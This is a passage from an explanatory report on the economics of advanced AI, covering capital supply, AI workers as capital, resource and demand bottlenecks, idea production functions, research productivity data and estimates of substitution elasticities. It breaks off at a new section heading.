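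Some models calculate the best investment rate instead of fixing it. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses a combined model of the economy and the climate to calculate the best rate of investment in AI. When AI only speeds up innovation, the best rate falls over time as ideas get harder to find. When AI only automates tasks, the best rate generally rises, because the benefits of automation arrive gradually. When AI does both, the rate first falls and later rises. A planner chooses these rates in the model, and actual savers may not follow them.

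### The elasticity of capital supply

Korinek and colleagues summarise savers' decisions in one number, the elasticity of capital supply (ε), rather than modelling them. The rental rate is what a firm pays for a year's use of capital. For every 1 percent by which AI raises this rate, the capital stock is ε percent larger than it would have been without AI. In their model, the rental rate without AI is 11.5 percent of the capital's value, made up of 5 percent for wear and a net return of 6.5 percent.

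If ε is zero, the capital stock doesn't respond to AI, as in the fixed-capital case. If ε is infinite, any amount of capital is available at the same return, as it might be in a small country that can borrow from the rest of the world.

Korinek and colleagues use a baseline ε of 3, half the value of about 6 implied by the supply schedule in an earlier study by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo. Those three economists called their own number conservative because much of the evidence suggests that capital responds less than that, and their schedule describes an economy that takes decades to settle. Korinek and colleagues chose 3 because they look only as far as 2030. At that value, a rise of one percentage point in the net return increases capital by about 26 percent. They acknowledge that nobody has measured ε.

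So they also ran their scenarios with other values. The results below are for their extreme scenario, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Each quantity is shown relative to an economy without AI.

| ε | GDP | Capital stock | Average wage | Net return to capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up 21 percent | up 34 percent | down 9 percent | 10.3 percent |
| 3 | up 32 percent | up 56 percent | up 10 percent | 8.3 percent |
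| 6 | up 37 percent | up 67 percent | up 18 percent | 7.5 percent |
| Infinite | up 43 percent | up 82 percent | up 30 percent | 6.5 percent |

The GDP gain in the bottom row is twice that in the top row, but the effect on wages has the opposite sign. When AI takes over a task, the pay for that task goes to capital, and firms need more machines. If machines are slow to arrive, their owners can charge more, and each 1 percent rise in the rental rate lowers wages by about two-thirds of a percent. Korinek and colleagues also describe a case with slow capital supply and heavy automation that saves only moderate amounts on each task. In that case, GDP rises by 7.2 percent, while total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of what GDP would have been without AI.

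Nobody designed this schedule for a hundredfold workforce, but the equations still give an answer:

| ε | Output under Cobb-Douglas | Output at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 32 | 12 |
| 3 | 52 | 50 |
| Infinite | 100 | 100 |

At ε = 3, the value of σ makes little difference to output. A lower σ makes machines scarcer, which reduces output, but the scarcity also raises the return on machines and so draws in more of them. At this value of ε the two effects roughly cancel. A low estimate of σ is therefore weak evidence that output will be low, unless capital supply is also sluggish.

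The ε = 3 row can't describe 2030, however. It requires 19 to 29 times today's capital, whereas Korinek and colleagues chose ε = 3 for a scenario in which capital grows by about half. Their schedule also leaves out the time needed to build the capital. The row is better read as a guess about where saving would eventually take the economy, and the Solow paths give a rough idea of how long that might take.

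### When the workers are themselves capital

The analysis so far has assumed that the extra workers are free. In practice, AI workers need chips and electricity, and robots for physical work, which an economy has to buy out of the same savings that pay for factories. Growth therefore starts more slowly, but the old limit on it disappears because the economy can keep adding AI workers for as long as it can pay for them.

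Erdil and Besiroglu work this through with a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour's share is 0.7 and technology never improves. Savings go partly into AI workers, at a price c for each, and partly into other capital. In the long run the economy holds 70 percent of its wealth as AI workers and 30 percent as everything else. It then grows at a constant rate, which is proportional to s/c^0.7, if depreciation is small enough to ignore. For growth to exceed 30 percent a year, which is their threshold for explosive growth, the price has to satisfy

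c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000.

They estimate c from the computing power of the human brain, about 10^15 calculations a second. That much computing cost about $15,000 at 2023 hardware prices. The condition then holds if the economy saves about 20 percent of its output, as Western countries have done. If chips and other capital wear out by 30 percent a year, the economy has to save about 40 percent, as some East Asian countries have done.

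Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that the brain estimate could easily be ten times too low. At $150,000 per worker, the economy would have to save everything it produced. They expect falling prices to help, because hardware costs halve roughly every two and a half years and so fall tenfold in a little over eight. Physical work is harder to bring under the limit. An industrial robot for a job such as spot welding costs around $100,000, and adding that to the $15,000 per worker raises the required saving rate to 83 percent. Mass production would make robots cheaper, though nobody knows by how much.

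The choice of Cobb-Douglas affects the result even more than these prices do. Because an AI worker costs only $15,000, compared with the $424,000 of capital that an American worker uses today, the optimal mix under the formula has about 66 times as many workers per dollar of other capital as there are now. That ratio is far outside the range of any data, in the region where results differ most between values of σ.

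Putting the $15,000 worker into the economy of the Solow example, with 5 percent depreciation on everything, gives these lasting growth rates:

| σ | Saving 17.5 percent | Saving 35 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 percent a year | 33 percent a year |
| 0.5 | 3 percent a year | 12 percent a year |

At σ = 0.5, the best mix has only about six and a half times as many workers per machine as today, because any additional workers would stand idle. Even if AI workers cost nothing, growth at σ = 0.5 could not exceed 7.5 percent a year with today's saving rate, and reaching 30 percent would require the economy to save about half its output. Cheap AI labour can end the slowdown that the Solow model predicts without producing explosive growth. Better technology would raise all these growth rates.

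Erdil and Besiroglu themselves raise another difficulty. When a human population doubles, the economy can make twice as many of the same things for twice as many people. AI workers don't need food or housing, so their output has to go towards more consumption for each existing person or more investment. Erdil and Besiroglu think much of this is possible without new inventions, since raising everyone to the living standard of the richest residents would multiply output many times over in most countries.

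### Land, energy, minerals and time

Saving can pay for more chips and factories, but it can't create land, and some things take time however much anyone spends. In the debate with Clancy, Besiroglu argued that a resource can seriously limit growth only if it meets three conditions: the economy depends on it, it is very hard to replace even with advanced technology, and even a great effort couldn't increase its supply, say, tenfold.

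A small calculation shows what the conditions do. Suppose that a natural resource receives 5 percent of national income, that the economy can't easily replace it (σ = 0.5), and that workers and machines both multiply by 100 while the resource stays fixed. Output is then

1/(0.95/100 + 0.05) = 16.8 times today's,

and it can never exceed 20 times. If better technology raises σ to 1, output reaches 79 times. If σ stays at 0.5 but the supply of the resource grows tenfold, output reaches 69 times.

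Under Besiroglu's third condition, a resource whose supply can grow tenfold is not a serious limit, yet in the last figure above, such a resource reduces the hundredfold gain by almost a third. His test fits the question he was debating, which was whether growth could run at about 20 percent a year for a decade, because that would make the economy only about six times as large. The test is too lenient for a hundredfold or thousandfold expansion.

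Erdil and Besiroglu considered whether land and energy would limit growth. By their figures, sunlight brings the Earth about 1,000 times as much energy as people use, and built-up land covers about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold even if each unit of it needed as much land and energy as today. At 30 percent growth a year, that would take between 17 and 18 years, easily long enough to count as an explosion by their definition. But their land figures allow only a 67-fold increase, and even that would require cities and factories to cover every farm and forest. A thousandfold expansion would need much less land per unit of output and, at today's energy use per unit, about as much energy as they estimate the Earth receives from sunlight.

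They also tried to estimate the chance of an unforeseen limit. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the first farming societies, and one new bottleneck appeared in that time, the slow growth of population. A simple statistical rule applied to this record gives a 40 percent chance that another will appear before growth speeds up tenfold. Because that figure rests on a single past case, it shows little more than that an unforeseen limit is possible. After looking at specific resources, they lowered their estimate substantially and judged it unlikely that such limits would prevent explosive growth.

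Clancy doubted that any one bottleneck would be enough, but argued that they add up. Rare minerals hold back some industries, while crops take a season to grow and drug trials have to wait for diseases to progress. Investors can relieve many of these limits, but only industry by industry. Besiroglu answered that firms could run many experiments at once and use simulations to avoid some of them. That helps research more than construction, where a foundation still has to set before the walls go up.

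The *Annual Economic Report 2026* from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, reports growing bottlenecks in electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment, though it expects them to be temporary. Models of AI and growth mostly leave out such bottlenecks. The documentation of *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation that includes investment in computing, lists resource bottlenecks as a future extension that could substantially change the timing and extent of AI deployment.

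### Whether consumer demand could run short

All the calculations above assume that somebody buys whatever the economy can produce. The BIS economist Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) questions this in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, arguing that large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes into investment, and that the shrinking consumer market could then deprive AI innovation of its returns.

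The argument is that workers spend most of their wages on consumer goods, while owners of capital reinvest more of their income. Automation moves income from workers to owners, so investment takes a larger share of output and consumption a smaller one. A firm deciding whether to automate another task expects too few customers and drops the project, so automation stalls even though the technology works.

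The BIS ran a model with these two kinds of household and with firms that invest in innovation only when they expect it to pay. Depending on the settings, growth stays at 2 percent a year, rises by a fixed amount, explodes, or runs into what the BIS calls a demand bottleneck. In a bottleneck, growth and interest rates first rise and later fall below their historical trends. Labour's share of income falls, but less than when growth explodes.

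These outcomes follow from parameters that the modeller varies, above all how much the rewards for innovation depend on consumer spending. The BIS describes that dependence as uncertain, along with how quickly competition will erode AI firms' profits and how soon their products will become obsolete. The simulations therefore show that a demand bottleneck is possible, but not how likely it is.

Consumption can also grow while its share of output falls. In the Solow example with σ = 0.5, suppose saving doubles to 35 percent on the day the workforce multiplies. Total consumption still almost doubles at once, because output has risen so much. But human wages have practically vanished by then, so nearly all of that spending has to come from owners of capital or people who receive transfers. The argument is strongest if owners keep reinvesting and nobody redistributes. It is weaker if AI firms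 can earn their returns by selling to other firms that are still building, which could go on for a long time in an economy with 350 years' worth of capital to add.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) also starts from the spending lost when workers are replaced, but it predicts too much automation. Each firm keeps the full saving from replacing its workers, while its rivals lose most of the spending, so firms automate more than is good for them as a group. In the model, this problem remains even if owners spend their profits back into the economy. Whether lost demand slows automation or only makes it wasteful therefore depends on how far ahead firms look.

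Two replies address the broader worry about demand. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, agree that AI can depress spending and cause a slump, but find that a central bank can turn the slump into a boom by loosening monetary policy, though it then faces a harder short-run choice between inflation and employment. Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, worked through several models and concluded that the economy would probably not shrink, because the assumptions needed for that are too extreme. Imas found that under milder assumptions lost demand could still push growth towards the lower end of current forecasts, but that governments have tools to counteract it. Neither reply deals directly with the long-run incentive to innovate, the part of the BIS argument that cheaper credit would do least to repair.

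## Research effort: what theory and the record say about more researchers

The calculations so far held technology fixed. But some of the extra workers could do research, and successful research raises total factor productivity (TFP), so the same labour and capital produce more.

Research can have a large effect because any number of people can use an idea at once. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the example of a solar panel design, which a second factory can use without taking it from the first. A machine or worker can be in only one place at a time, so doubling output with today's ideas requires doubling both machines and workers. If the designs improve as well, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and the argument that AI could make growth explosive depends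 on it.

### The idea production function

Economists write the rate at which ideas arrive as

new ideas per year = ν × R^λ × A^φ.

A is the stock of ideas already found, measured by how productive they make the economy. R is research effort, and ν only sets the units. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers add at a given moment. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas in a year. At lower values they find less than twice as many, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if old discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if new ones get harder because people have already found the easy ones.

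Dividing by A gives the growth rate of ideas, g = ν × R^λ × A^(φ−1). If φ is exactly 1, A drops out and a constant number of researchers produces a constant growth rate. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last, so growth lasts only if research effort keeps rising. Economists call the second case semi-endogenous growth.

Suppose φ is below 1 and research effort jumps a hundredfold, then goes on growing at its old pace. Ideas first grow much faster. As A rises, A^(φ−1) shrinks and pulls the growth rate back down until it reaches its old value g. Setting ν × R^λ × A^(φ−1) equal to g and solving for A gives

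A = (ν × R^λ / g)^(1/(1−φ)), so A is proportional to R^(λ/(1−φ)).

In this theory, more research therefore raises the level of ideas but not their long-run growth rate. Korinek and colleagues set λ at 1 and 1 − φ at 2.86, which makes the long-run exponent 0.35. With that exponent, a hundred times the research effort eventually leads to 5 times as many ideas, and a thousand times the effort leads to 11 times as many.

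They converted their exponent from an estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which measures ideas by TFP and research by the number of researchers that research spending could hire. In those units, 1 − φ is 3.1 and the exponent is 0.32, so 100 times as many researchers would raise TFP by a factor of 4.4, and 1,000 times as many would raise it by a factor of 9.3.

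The formula also gives the time this takes. The table shows how many times larger the stock of ideas is than it would have been without the extra research. It assumes that ideas would otherwise grow by 1.67 percent a year, as in the model of Korinek and colleagues. The last two rows lower λ to 0.5 and adjust φ to keep the long-run exponent at 0.35.

| Research effort | λ | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years | In the end |
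|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 times | 1 | 3.9 | 8.0 | 9.9 | 10.8 | 11.2 |
| 100 times | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 times | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 8.8 | 11.2 |

When researchers duplicate each other's work more, the same gain takes decades longer. Steady growth in the past can't show which value of λ is right. If research effort and ideas both grow at constant rates, dividing the growth rate of ideas by that of research effort gives only the ratio λ/(1 − φ), so both halves of the table fit the same history.

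The final gains also depend on the long-run exponent. If λ were 0.5 and φ kept its original value, the exponent would halve, and the final gains would be factors of 2.2 and 3.3. If λ were 1 and 1 − φ were 1 instead of 2.86, the stock of ideas would eventually rise in proportion to research effort.

### What happened when research effort grew

Bloom and colleagues tested whether constant research effort produces constant growth, as many growth models assume. They defined research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. If the assumption holds, research productivity should stay constant.

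Bloom, Jones and colleagues used TFP growth in each decade to measure the output of research across the American economy. They measured research effort by dividing spending on research, software and other intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. In the 2017 working-paper version of the study, they found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while TFP growth had stayed level or fallen, so research productivity had dropped by a factor of 41. Research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the United States has to double its research effort over that period to keep growth steady.

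That average could mislead if researchers keep moving into new products. Each product might then have as many researchers as before and improve as fast as before, while the total number of researchers climbs. So they also looked at single products, diseases and individual firms. The last column below uses their estimates of 1 − φ, with λ set to 1, to calculate the long-run gain if research in that field alone rose a hundredfold.

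| Case | Change in research productivity per year | 1 − φ | Long-run gain from 100 times the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3 percent | 3.4 | 3.9 times |
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | −6.8 percent | 0.2 | 10 billion times |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | −6.2 to −9.9 percent | 4.5 to 7.2 | 1.9 to 2.8 times |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | −3.3 to −6.1 percent | 3.7 to 6.8 | 2.0 to 3.5 times |
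| Sales of listed firms, over three decades | −11.1 percent | 1.1 | 66 times |

Chips are the best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, but by the end each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Even so, relative to progress, ideas have become harder to find more slowly in chips than in the other fields. Research productivity fell by 7 percent a year while chip density grew by 35 percent a year, and 7/35 gives the 0.2 in the table. The result in the last column is impossible, because it would put far more transistors on a flat chip than its surface has atoms. An exponent that fits an 18-fold rise in research well can therefore fail completely for a hundredfold rise.

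The medical results vary more. Research productivity in heart disease, measured as lives saved relative to research effort, fell by 3.7 percent a year if effort is counted in publications and by 7.2 percent if it is counted in clinical trials. For all cancers, the figures are 0.6 and 5.7 percent. In two of the cancer series, productivity rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before falling, so research in a field can get easier for a while. Productivity also rose in one of the two calculations for cotton yields, by 1.3 percent a year.

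The firm data cover a select group, American listed companies that report research spending, and use sales as a rough measure of ideas. Among the 469 firms that Bloom and colleagues could follow for three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold and research productivity fell by a factor of 9.2. In the two-decade sample, research productivity rose at 22 percent of firms and stayed constant at almost none.

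A hundredfold increase in research effort is 6.6 doublings. At one doubling every 13 years, it would keep growth steady for 86 years, and a thousandfold increase would do so for 130 years. If the same relationship held for a sudden jump, 100 times the research effort would eventually produce as much new technology as 86 years of ordinary progress, which is a large increase but far less than a hundredfold one.

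But the record contains no sudden jump. The 23-fold rise took about seventy years, during which new researchers, all of them human, trained under older ones and had time to read what others had found. Effort is also measured by total spending, which includes laboratories and equipment as well as salaries. The rise therefore reflects growth in the whole research enterprise, rather than just the addition of researchers to existing laboratories.

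The decline in research productivity may not come from ideas becoming harder to find. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may have shifted towards research that protects their market position. If so, AI researchers working on other goals could do better than the record suggests.

### When output buys researchers

A one-time jump in the workforce already shows how ideas add to the gains described earlier. Suppose effective labour rises a hundredfold, capital has had time to follow, and research keeps its share of spending. Without new ideas, output is 100 times today's. But a larger output pays for more research, which raises output and the research budget again. With the exponent of 0.35, the process settles where

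A = (100 × A)^0.35, which gives A = 12.

Output ends at about 1,200 times what it would have been. If people and AI workers are interchangeable, wages end at 12 times what they would have been, whereas without new ideas they only recovered to that baseline. For a thousandfold workforce, the same calculation gives 41 times the ideas and 41,000 times the output, far beyond the point where land and energy would start to limit output.

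Growth still returns to its old rate in these examples, because the workforce multiplied once and then stopped. If firms can go on buying AI workers, it need not. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as Y = A × K^β, where K covers everything that money can add to, AI workers included. Let Z be the total investment made so far, divided in fixed proportions between K and research. The feedback then follows in a few steps, with λ at 1 and wear on machines left out:

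- K is proportional to Z.
- A is eventually proportional to Z^0.32, on the estimate from Bloom and colleagues.
- Output is therefore proportional to Z^(β + 0.32).
- A fixed share of output is added to Z each year, so Z grows at a rate proportional to Y/Z, or Z^(β + 0.32 − 1).

If β + 0.32 is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as the economy grows. In today's economy, money can add machines but not people, so β is capital's share of 0.4. The sum is 0.72, and growth fades unless the population rises. If AI can do all human work, constant returns make β equal to 1 and the sum 1.32. Every doubling of Z raises the growth rate by 25 percent, so each doubling takes 80 percent as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings take only five times as long as the first. Output would become infinite by a definite date, which is impossible, so the equation must stop being true before then.

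The condition holds for any β above 0.68, and Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth is hard to avoid in such models once AI can replace labour. In the earlier resource example, a fixed input that receives 5 percent of income lowers β only to 0.95. But this assumes that its share stays at 5 percent. If the economy can't easily replace the resource, its share rises as everything else becomes plentiful. This lowers β, and once the economy is large enough, the sum drops below 1.

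Increasing returns are the first of three drivers of growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's review. The second is the speed at which firms could add AI workers, even without new ideas. This produced the 14 percent growth in the previous section's example, which assumed $15,000 workers and today's saving rate. Erdil and Besiroglu add that a delay of a few years between investing in workers and having them would lower growth only slightly. The third driver is the automation of many tasks within a short time. A tenfold rise in output is only a level effect, but if it takes under nine years, the economy grows by more than 30 percent a year during that period.

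The first two drivers are much stronger together. If the economy with 14 percent growth also has an idea production function, TFP growth starts at 1 percent a year, and research keeps its share of output, growth passes 30 percent after about fifteen years. Ideas make little difference for most of that time, and after five years TFP is only 7 percent higher than at the start.

Aghion, Jones and Jones studied the case where AI can do only part of the work. Their conclusion, as Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, is that automating research can produce ever-faster growth, but that essential tasks which resist automation can prevent it. A simple version shows what separates the two outcomes. Suppose AI can do a fraction f of human work, in research as well as production, and tasks combine by a Cobb-Douglas formula. Investment can then expand 0.4 + 0.6f of production, and f of research. Growth accelerates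 if

0.4 + 0.6f + 0.32f > 1,

which requires f to be above about 65 percent. If tasks are complements, no fixed fraction short of 100 percent is enough, because the remaining human tasks become weak links.

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calls these results a trivial consequence of knife-edge assumptions. In the simplest such model, output grows forever if the exponent on capital is exactly 1, but growth dies out if the exponent is slightly less. That objection is weak against Erdil and Besiroglu, whose condition allows any exponent down to 0.68.

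The Foundation for American Innovation's doubts about the 0.32 are harder to answer. It expects the return to research to fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply, unless a major breakthrough intervenes, and notes that economists estimated such returns at the scale of the present economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), published three years later, lists the return to research off the balanced growth path, meaning when growth is not steady, among the things that economists still have to measure.

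According to the critique, increasing returns in one firm also need not add up to increasing returns for the economy. A pizzeria can keep reinvesting in better pizza, but eventually some customers will want hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza may be useless for hamburgers. Some growth models build on this and let new products absorb all the extra research. Davidson looked at one by the economist Pietro Peretto, which requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population and implies that output would become infinite if a government banned new firms. Neither seems likely. Research productivity has also fallen inside individual firms, which counts against the idea that new products keep it constant.

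The critique also points out that TFP reflects institutions as well as technology. Migrants from poor countries close 40 percent or more of the wage gap with Americans as soon as they arrive, so much of a rich country's productivity must come from its technology and institutions. More researchers would improve the technology, but it is less clear how they would affect courts or building permits.

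### A thousandfold more people

The feedback between output and researchers may already have happened once, with people. The world's population has grown roughly a thousandfold since farming began, from a few million to more than 8 billion. In the data Davidson uses, growth in world output first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900.

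Idea-based theories of history explain the acceleration by a feedback loop in which better techniques produced more food, which fed more people, who had more ideas. Around 1880 the loop broke in the richest countries, because families began to have fewer children as incomes rose. Since then, growth in income per person in those countries has been roughly constant. This matches the condition derived above, in which the sum exceeds 1 when output creates workers and is 0.72 when it doesn't.

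The economist Michael Kremer looked for a test of this in 1993. Comparing population and technology over time can't settle much, because each is supposed to increase the other. According to Davidson, Kremer instead compared five regions that had developed in isolation, ranking them by population in 10,000 BCE and by technology in 1500. The two rankings were identical. If they were unrelated, the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 120.

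Something else may explain both rankings. Davidson notes that Eurasia seems to have started with more plants and animals suitable for farming than Australia had, which could explain its earlier farming even if having more inventors made no difference. Five regions are too few to separate the effect of population from that of any other advantages a region had.

The long-run data are also poor. Estimates of output and population in ancient times are so uncertain that economists can't tell whether growth sped up smoothly, as the loop implies, or jumped around the time of the Industrial Revolution. Even the faster growth between 1500 and 1900 is consistent with a single slow jump, as the researcher Ben Garfinkel has proposed. David Roodman, then Davidson's colleague, fitted a model with increasing returns to data going back to 10,000 BCE. Its median forecast for the first year of 30 percent growth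 is 2043. But growth around the Industrial Revolution was faster than the model would have predicted, and growth since 1960 has been slower.

Davidson still thinks increasing returns were probably an important part of the explanation, and concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They give some weight to historians and economists who see institutions as the more basic cause of growth. If that view is right, a larger workforce alone might not achieve much.

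Kremer's evidence is the only record of a thousandfold rise in labour. It supports a link between population size and invention over very long periods, but it can't show how quickly a thousandfold increase would bring benefits if it happened within a decade or two. The rise Kremer studied took about twelve thousand years, and nearly all of the people were farmers, whose new ideas were by-products of other work.

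### Automating AI research first

AI companies are likely to automate their own research before other people's, and the feedback loop could be shorter there. Suppose better AI directly increases research capacity, so that R rises in proportion to A without anyone investing more. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ+φ−1). Growth accelerates if λ is greater than 1 − φ, that is, if the long-run exponent λ/(1 − φ) exceeds 1.

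The whole economy, with an exponent of about a third, falls far short of passing this test, while chips, with an exponent of 5, would pass easily if physical limits didn't intervene. Research in one field can therefore accelerate even if ideas are getting harder to find in every field. How much the rest of the economy gains depends on how useful that field's advances are to other fields.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. The model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better software might help engineers design better chips, which then run better software. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of the two loops is greater than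 the drag from ideas getting harder to find, even if neither loop is strong enough alone.

They also ran a simple simulation, fitted to trends in AI progress. Fully automating software research, along with just 5 percent of research in other sectors, led to a singularity within six years, meaning that growth in the model rose without limit. The 5 percent is much lower than the 65 percent in the simple calculation above because the simulation includes a sector where progress is fast and feeds into the others. The simple calculation misses this effect because it uses a single average exponent for the whole economy.

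It also makes the six years depend heavily on how hard ideas are to find in software, which is hard to infer from recent trends. AI has improved while companies were adding chips, staff and money all at once, so it is difficult to tell how much progress came from the researchers' thinking alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists among its open tasks estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration with economic feedback from data, and building a model that separates software, hardware and data.

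### Experiments, computing power and elapsed time

All these formulas treat research effort as one quantity. But research combines thinking with experiments, and experiments need patients, fields, test rigs or computers. Korinek and colleagues assume that physical tasks continue to limit research, which is one reason faster innovation adds little to growth by 2030 in their model. They think their estimate is probably a lower bound, because the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

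The CES formula from earlier gives a sense of how much this matters, assuming thinking and experiments each account for half of research spending. Nobody has measured that split, or the σ between thinking and experiments, for research in general, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism. The ideas columns use the exponent of 0.35.

| Thinking | Experiments | Effective research, σ = 0.5 | Ideas in the end | Effective research, σ = 1 | Ideas in the end |
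|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | unchanged | 2.0 times | 1.3 times | 10 times | 2.2 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 18 times | 2.8 times | 32 times | 3.3 times |
| 100 times | 100 times | 100 times | 5.0 times | 100 times | 5.0 times |

If thinking and experiments are complements and no new laboratories are built, the fivefold gain shrinks to about 27 percent, and a thousandfold increase in thinking would produce almost exactly the same gain. The bottom row is closest to what Bloom and colleagues observed, because they measure research effort by total spending, on equipment as well as people. Anyone who applies their exponent to AI thinkers alone assumes that experiments multiply too.

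Computing power is the scarce input in AI research. Chips that run AI researchers can't run those researchers' experiments at the same time, so a company that multiplies its digital staff a hundredfold on a given stock of chips leaves each one less computing power for experiments. Better software may let each experiment use fewer chips. Whether that happens fast enough to make up for the smaller share is one of the main disagreements about how far software alone can speed up AI progress.

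Davidson and colleagues found that their result holds despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The same CES example shows why. If AI learned to replace most experiments with simulation, so that only 5 percent of research still depended on a fixed supply of tests, 100 times the thinking at σ = 0.5 would raise effective research 17-fold instead of twofold, and ideas would end 2.7 times higher. Coey similarly argues that innovators go where the bottlenecks are. But a simulation has to be accurate, and in fields such as medicine people usually find out whether it is by running the experiment.

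Waiting time is harder to reduce, since neither more researchers nor faster ones can shorten a growing season or the course of a disease. The idea production function leaves out waiting time. With 100 times the research effort and λ = 1, it has ideas growing at 167 percent a year from the first day, which is hard to believe. Suppose instead that waiting times limit the extra growth in ideas to 10 percent a year. Hundredfold and thousandfold efforts then produce the same growth over the first decade, and the stock of ideas ends at 2.6 times what it would have been without the extra research. Without the limit, it would be 3.6 times as large with the hundredfold effort and 8.0 times with the thousandfold one. After 25 years, the hundredfold effort has nearly caught up with its unlimited path, at 4.2 times compared with 4.4, while the thousandfold effort has reached 8.0 times compared with 9.9.

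A delay of this kind mostly postpones the gains. A fixed supply of experiments is more serious because, when σ is low, it permanently removes most of the gains. For a forecaster, knowing how easily thinking can replace experiments therefore matters more than knowing whether there will be 100 or 1,000 times as many researchers. That ease of substitution can't be estimated from the record of research spending, because researchers and their laboratories have always grown together.

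## Statistical estimates of how well inputs replace one another

Economists have published thousands of estimates of σ, nearly all of which measure how easily capital and labour replace each other. The calculations in the earlier sections also depend on how easily one task replaces another and how well an AI worker can replace a person. These are separate elasticities, and an estimate of one is only weak evidence about the others.

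### Three elasticities

The elasticity between capital and labour determines how much a hundredfold workforce can produce with today's machines, and how quickly an economy short of machines can build more. The weak-links calculations depend on the elasticity between tasks.

The elasticity of substitution between AI and human workers on the same task determines whether a modeller can add them together into one labour force. Jones and Tonetti treat machines and people as perfect substitutes within a task. Korinek and colleagues divide each task into instances, such as individual contract reviews, and assume an elasticity of 0.5 between those AI performs and those people perform. Suppose AI and lawyers each do half of all reviews, and AI's output then rises a hundredfold. If AI and human reviews are perfect substitutes, the supply of reviews rises about 50-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it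 only doubles, because extra AI reviews don't help clients whose contracts still go to a lawyer. Neither paper estimates this elasticity from data.

### The same history fits many values of σ

One way to estimate σ is to compare changes in prices and quantities over time. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of using machines, and firms respond with 5 percent more capital per worker, the estimate of σ is 0.5. This method assumes that firms had no other reason to want more machines, though they often do when technology improves.

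Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez, quoted in Stewart and Li's *Are Factor Biases and Substitution Identifiable?*, showed in 1978 that a production function with any elasticity could have generated the same history of one economy, if technical change may favour one input over the other. Economists call this an identification problem. It resembles trying to work out how buyers respond to the price of coffee from past prices and sales when tastes may have changed too.

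Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, gives American figures that illustrate the problem. From 1987 to 2021, capital per unit of labour grew by 1.7 percent a year in the private sector, and wages relative to the cost of capital grew by 0.9 percent. If firms minimise their costs, these figures satisfy

1.7 = σ × 0.9 + (1 − σ) × b,

where b is how much faster technology raised the productivity of labour than that of capital, in percentage points a year. For any σ except 1, some value of b makes the equation true. TFP grew by 0.58 percent a year, which makes it possible to split b between the two inputs:

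| σ | Yearly growth in labour's productivity | Yearly growth in capital's productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 percent | −0.6 percent |
| 0.5 | 1.6 percent | −0.9 percent |
| 0.7 | 2.0 percent | −1.5 percent |
| 1.5 | 0.3 percent | 1.0 percent |
| 2 | 0.6 percent | 0.5 percent |

Every row reproduces all three observed growth rates exactly. Capital productivity falls in the top three, which can happen even if every machine has improved. Automation spreads the same machines over more tasks, and when tasks are complements, this appears in the accounts as falling capital productivity. The negative numbers are therefore compatible with a low σ, although Young calculates that σ would have to exceed 1.38 for both productivities to have grown.

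Estimating σ from such a history requires an assumption about technical change. One well-known method assumes that the productivity of each input follows a smooth curve over time, and its inventors reported encouraging results for the United States and the euro area. Stewart and Li tried it on Canadian data for 1961 to 2012, which they considered unusually well suited to it. They found several competing solutions and could not determine σ.

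Young assumes instead that shocks to the productivity of different inputs are unrelated. Young calls this assumption heroic. The best-fitting model for 61 American industries puts σ between capital and labour at around 0.5. In an intermediate result that holds each input's share of income at its average, σ = 0.573 and σ = 1.46 fit the data equally well. For a thousandfold workforce with today's machines, the lower value implies 3.4 times today's output and the higher one about 250 times. The variation in income shares across industries and years favours low values.

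### Using wages in different towns

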